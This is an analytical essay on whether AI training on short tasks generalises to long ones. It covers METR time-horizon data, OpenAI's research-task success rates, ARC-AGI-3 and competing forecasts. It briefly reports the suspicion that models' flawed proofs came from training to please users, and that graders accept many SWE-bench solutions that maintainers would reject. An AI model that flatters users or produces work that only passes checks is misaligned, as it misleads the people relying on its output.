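*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. An accompanying document, *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), describes the scenario's Agent-3, a fictional system that can do all the work of a research engineer, including jobs that take weeks. Very little of its training data consists of week-long tasks, and most of the rest consists of much shorter ones, such as maths puzzles and coding problems. Agent-3 generalises to the longer work because it is capable enough and its training tasks are diverse enough.

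This assumption greatly affects the cost. If one episode in 1,000 lasted a week and the rest lasted a minute, training would cost about 11 times as much as with minute-long episodes alone. If every episode lasted a week, it would cost 10,080 times as much.

There is a simple way in which short practice could help with long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's success rate falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time:

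chance of success = 0.5^(task length / half-life)

An agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of eight-hour tasks. If practice on short tasks halves its rate of fatal mistakes, its half-life doubles, and it can complete half of four-hour tasks without having trained on any. But this works only if long tasks consist of the same kinds of step as short ones. A long project also requires the agent to decide what to do next and notice when the plan no longer makes sense, and a short puzzle may require neither.

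Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, expected training to carry over much less to new tasks. In this view, a language model can solve problems whose solutions appear in its training data, and problems close to those. More training lets it solve more problems but leaves gaps between them. RL would therefore make models reliable tools for some fixed tasks, but they would fail outside them. Ruthenis took real agency to mean staying on target after a task has become far more complex than anything the model has memorised, and models seemed hardly better at this than GPT-3.5 had been.

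*A Bear Case* also argues that if language models had even the beginnings of agency, AutoGPT would have brought it out in 2023. In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis added that asking a model to think step by step had improved its reasoning scores almost at once, while no prompt had done the same for agency. One reader replied that prompting had not produced the long, self-correcting reasoning of newer models either. That reasoning appeared only after RL on problems with checkable answers, so the failure of prompts was weak evidence about what training could do.

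Ruthenis gave about a 20 per cent chance that some way of using language models would still lead to runaway progress, and named AI solving mathematics as one development that might invalidate the forecast.

### Whether models can go beyond human data

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), the AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen discussed how soon there might be a general AI that rapidly improves itself. By Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski put the chance of one by 2029 at around 50 per cent. Benson-Tilsen thought such confidence unjustified.

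Benson-Tilsen mainly argued that a powerful mind depends on many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and researchers have only a few. Language models can perform well without these ideas because they learn from people who have already done the thinking. A child, by contrast, largely works out for itself what a chair is and then attaches the word to the idea. Because humans generate most of the training data, progress might stall around human level.

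Demski agreed that text prediction has such a limit, but argued that each new training method had raised the limit. Text prediction is limited by what people can write, and training on human preferences by what people can recognise as a better answer, which is usually a higher standard. RL with checkable answers can go further, since a program can confirm that an answer is right even if no person could have found it. This directly trains only skills that a program can check, so Demski was also assuming that it would improve other skills to some extent.

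An audience member at a live version of the debate compared this to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming of language models but should expect others that nobody had noticed yet. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like, and that they don't have to fix everything themselves, because models that became good enough at AI research could find the remaining fixes.

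One commenter thought Benson-Tilsen had overlooked a stronger argument, which was how bad the models of 2025 were at agency. Claude had recently run a small vending-machine business, and the commenter thought a high-school student would have run it better. The commenter said that an agent that could do realistic software tasks of more than 8 to 16 hours would change their mind.

### How METR measures task length

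The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled people do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and similar fields, and timed them. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. For each agent, the team fitted a curve relating its chance of success, p, to the time t that people needed:

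ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's ability and β how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so this horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is about 1.39, so if β were 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of about 24 minutes.

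The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. This weakens the link between the horizon and Cotra's model, because a task that takes a person a week may be a much shorter episode for an agent and so require less compute to train on.

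The table uses figures from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
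| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger reasoning and better tool use, skills that short tasks can also train. Growth then sped up to tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Faisal reports the same doubling time for November 2026, so the slowdown has not yet appeared.

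### Criticisms of the measurements

The figures for the longest tasks are the least certain. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and the results therefore gave little indication of its upper limit. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, which should help, although their lengths are also partly estimates.

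A tenfold increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth.

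Other critics accept the numbers but question what they mean. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar, and that some of the recent improvement probably comes from tools and scaffolds rather than from the models. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Witkin also stresses that programs score every task, that no task involves dealing with other agents, and that few tasks penalize mistakes. METR says much the same about its tasks, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

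The criticism about automatic scoring matters most here, because RL works best where a program can check the answer. If METR's tasks resemble the ones developers train on, rising horizons are weak evidence of progress on other work. In its November update, METR tested this with tasks that require judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they suggest that progress on checkable work has not fully carried over to judgement.

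### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests generality more directly. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

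The gap of almost 30 points between the two setups comes from the software around the model. OpenAI had earlier raised the score of another model, GPT-5.6, by changing two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could compress a long history. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning about a game has to redo it, however well it was trained.

Even 70.3 per cent is a very large improvement in eight months, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only solve problems close to their training data. Another possible explanation is that developers trained their models on similar games once they knew the format. The models would still have had to generalise to new games, but only as CoinRun agents generalised to new levels. Since the companies rarely publish their training environments, outsiders can't tell how far the models had to generalise.

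### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real work that its researchers gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 46 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two of the figures in this table, for technical questions and for building environments.

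| Type of task | Success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25 |

Part of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If they delegate more of the tasks that agents are good at, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. Changes in delegation could also lower the success rate, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant they have come to trust.

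The October figures also suggest that length is not the main obstacle. When task length doubled, the success rate fell from 46 to 35 per cent. If agents failed at a constant rate, it would have fallen to about 21 per cent, because doubling the length would square the chance of success. One would expect the smaller drop if agents can nearly always do some tasks and almost never do others, regardless of length. METR saw a similar pattern with GPT-5: on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of task seems to matter a great deal, which is a problem for any forecast that considers only length.

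OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks that take roughly two to four hours or a little less, whereas METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares horizons at 80 per cent success and finds about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave lengths more than 30 times greater. Part of the gap arises because the people METR times are new to each task. Someone who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task at OpenAI. The rest is probably because real work is messier than METR's tasks.

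Another of METR's measures gives a similar result. *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* (The Decoder) describes how METR compared what agents and people can achieve for the same money, using a project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The best agents made more progress per dollar than people on budgets up to about $3,300, but people did better on larger budgets. The agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents may do better.

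### How the forecasts have done

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of prediction, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

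These results favour short timelines, but they don't show why progress was fast. FrontierMath has checkable answers, so people could have predicted a high score whether they expected models to generalise broadly or to learn only what they practise.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record. According to Naam, its original forecast was that AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, measured on a scale like METR's, so it overestimated how quickly task length would grow. It may have underestimated the speed of research. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contributions, and that this is several months ahead of the scenario. The assumption about training data remains untested because, although horizons grew as it implies,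 nobody outside the companies knows what share of the training tasks were long.

*A Bear Case* has been largely inaccurate in its central forecast, which was that GPT-5 and its successors would bring only subtle improvements and that software agents would keep breaking down on complex projects. Time horizons have since grown from under two hours to about a week, and agents completed Minecraft over 27 hours. The exception Ruthenis allowed for has also partly come about, as AI has produced new results on long-standing open problems, including results in geometry and complexity theory that OpenAI has published. The paper's description of AI ability as uneven still holds. Success rates of 79 and 25 per cent on different parts of the same company's research seem to fit its picture of separate areas of competence, though these areas are much larger than Ruthenis expected.

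Demski was right that checkable answers would take models past the limits of human text, at least in mathematics. In 2025 Demski found that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic error, and suspected the cause was their training to please users rather than a fundamental inability. Models now prove new theorems, which supports this view. Benson-Tilsen's doubt about where ideas come from remains more plausible. OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on pretraining said they had developed ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent.

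The commenter asked for realistic tasks of more than 8 to 16 hours. METR's time horizon has passed that range, but OpenAI's agents still fail at most real tasks that take four to eight hours.

### General learning or one skill at a time

If the kind of task matters more than its length, it also matters how models learn new kinds of tasks. They may be learning in an increasingly general way, or developers may be building training environments for one missing skill after another.

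Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models become good at what they can practise, so their uneven abilities mostly follow the distribution of their training data. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that makes RL environments, which describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If RL generalised broadly, this would be a strange way to spend money, and Reed thinks the companies would have shown convincing evidence that it did by now.

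For most jobs, AI systems have little to practise on. The web contains a great deal of writing about negotiation but few records of each step in a real one. Programming is unusual because the text is the work itself. Reed compares training on descriptions of work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Simulations would not make up for the missing data, partly because it is hard to check whether they teach the right thing. Even in programming, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. In business, some of the data does not exist until customers respond to a real product.

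Reed concludes that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything, because reaching that level also requires deploying AI across the economy and learning from the results. One reader objected that generalisation can improve suddenly, so past unevenness may not be a good guide to the future. The small transformers that switched to a general method above a certain number of tasks show that such sudden improvement is possible, at least on very simple problems.

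Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts much of Reed's premise but not the conclusion. It distinguishes a trained network, which may be as narrow as AlphaZero's chess network, from the learning method behind it, which can transfer widely. The transformer, for example, was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robots. So even if today's models generalise poorly, automated researchers could design an algorithm that learns a new job from as little data as a person needs. They could develop it on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or a complex video game. Data would then be easy to get, since 1,000 people recording their work in a job for four months would supply over 300 years of experience.

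The argument depends on automated researchers existing, and Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay them. It also describes a later problem. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so AI may at first be worse at working with the new design. Forethought expects such problems to slow the acceleration but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

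Reed and Forethought therefore disagree mainly about whether developers can recognise a good learning algorithm without trying it on real work. Reed doubts that a data centre contains problems varied enough for this. The history of the transformer supports Forethought's view, since nobody needed robots to develop it. The transformer could then learn from robot data, but it needed a lot of it. Nobody has yet shown that an algorithm can learn most human jobs from as few examples as people need.

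A third view is that broad generalisation may not be necessary. In an online discussion, one participant doubted that building training environments could lead to general intelligence, comparing it to the expert systems of the 1980s, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge rule by rule. Another replied that companies can keep finding valuable skills that models lack, building environments for them and adding these to the next training run. This might automate most jobs within about a decade, even if models still learned far less efficiently than people.

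Whether that is affordable depends on how many environments each job requires. Suppose there are 1,000 important jobs, each needs 1,000 environments, and each environment takes an engineer a week to build. That is a million weeks of work, or about 20,000 years, and would cost $6 billion at $300,000 a year. If each job needed 100,000 environments, the cost would be $600 billion. Automation could reduce the cost, but building environments is among the tasks OpenAI's agents do worst, and they succeed only 29 per cent of the time. Another objection in the same discussion was that a model could learn every task in a manager's job and still be unable to manage, because a project is more than a collection of tasks.

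*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR, in its review of Anthropic, saw no sign that a shortage of data, computation or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this. METR's estimate of progress also relied on easily checked tasks, where Reed would expect models to keep improving.

The three views imply different outcomes for the next few years. If Reed is right, abilities will stay uneven even after AI can do most AI research, and AI will gain skills such as management and negotiation only as companies deploy it in those areas and collect the data. If Forethought is right, AI research will speed up for a period while many other jobs change little, and then most work in competitive industries will be automated within about a year. If covering skills one by one is enough, the gaps will close steadily, starting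 with the most commercially valuable skills, without any sudden improvement in how efficiently models learn.

A useful early sign would be how many environments a model needs to learn an unfamiliar kind of work. If that number falls sharply from one generation of models to the next, training is producing more general learners, but if it stays about the same while scores rise, developers are mostly adding skills. Companies could measure this by keeping whole fields of work out of training, as DIVE did on a small scale with its biology and medical tools, but they have published few such tests of their largest models.
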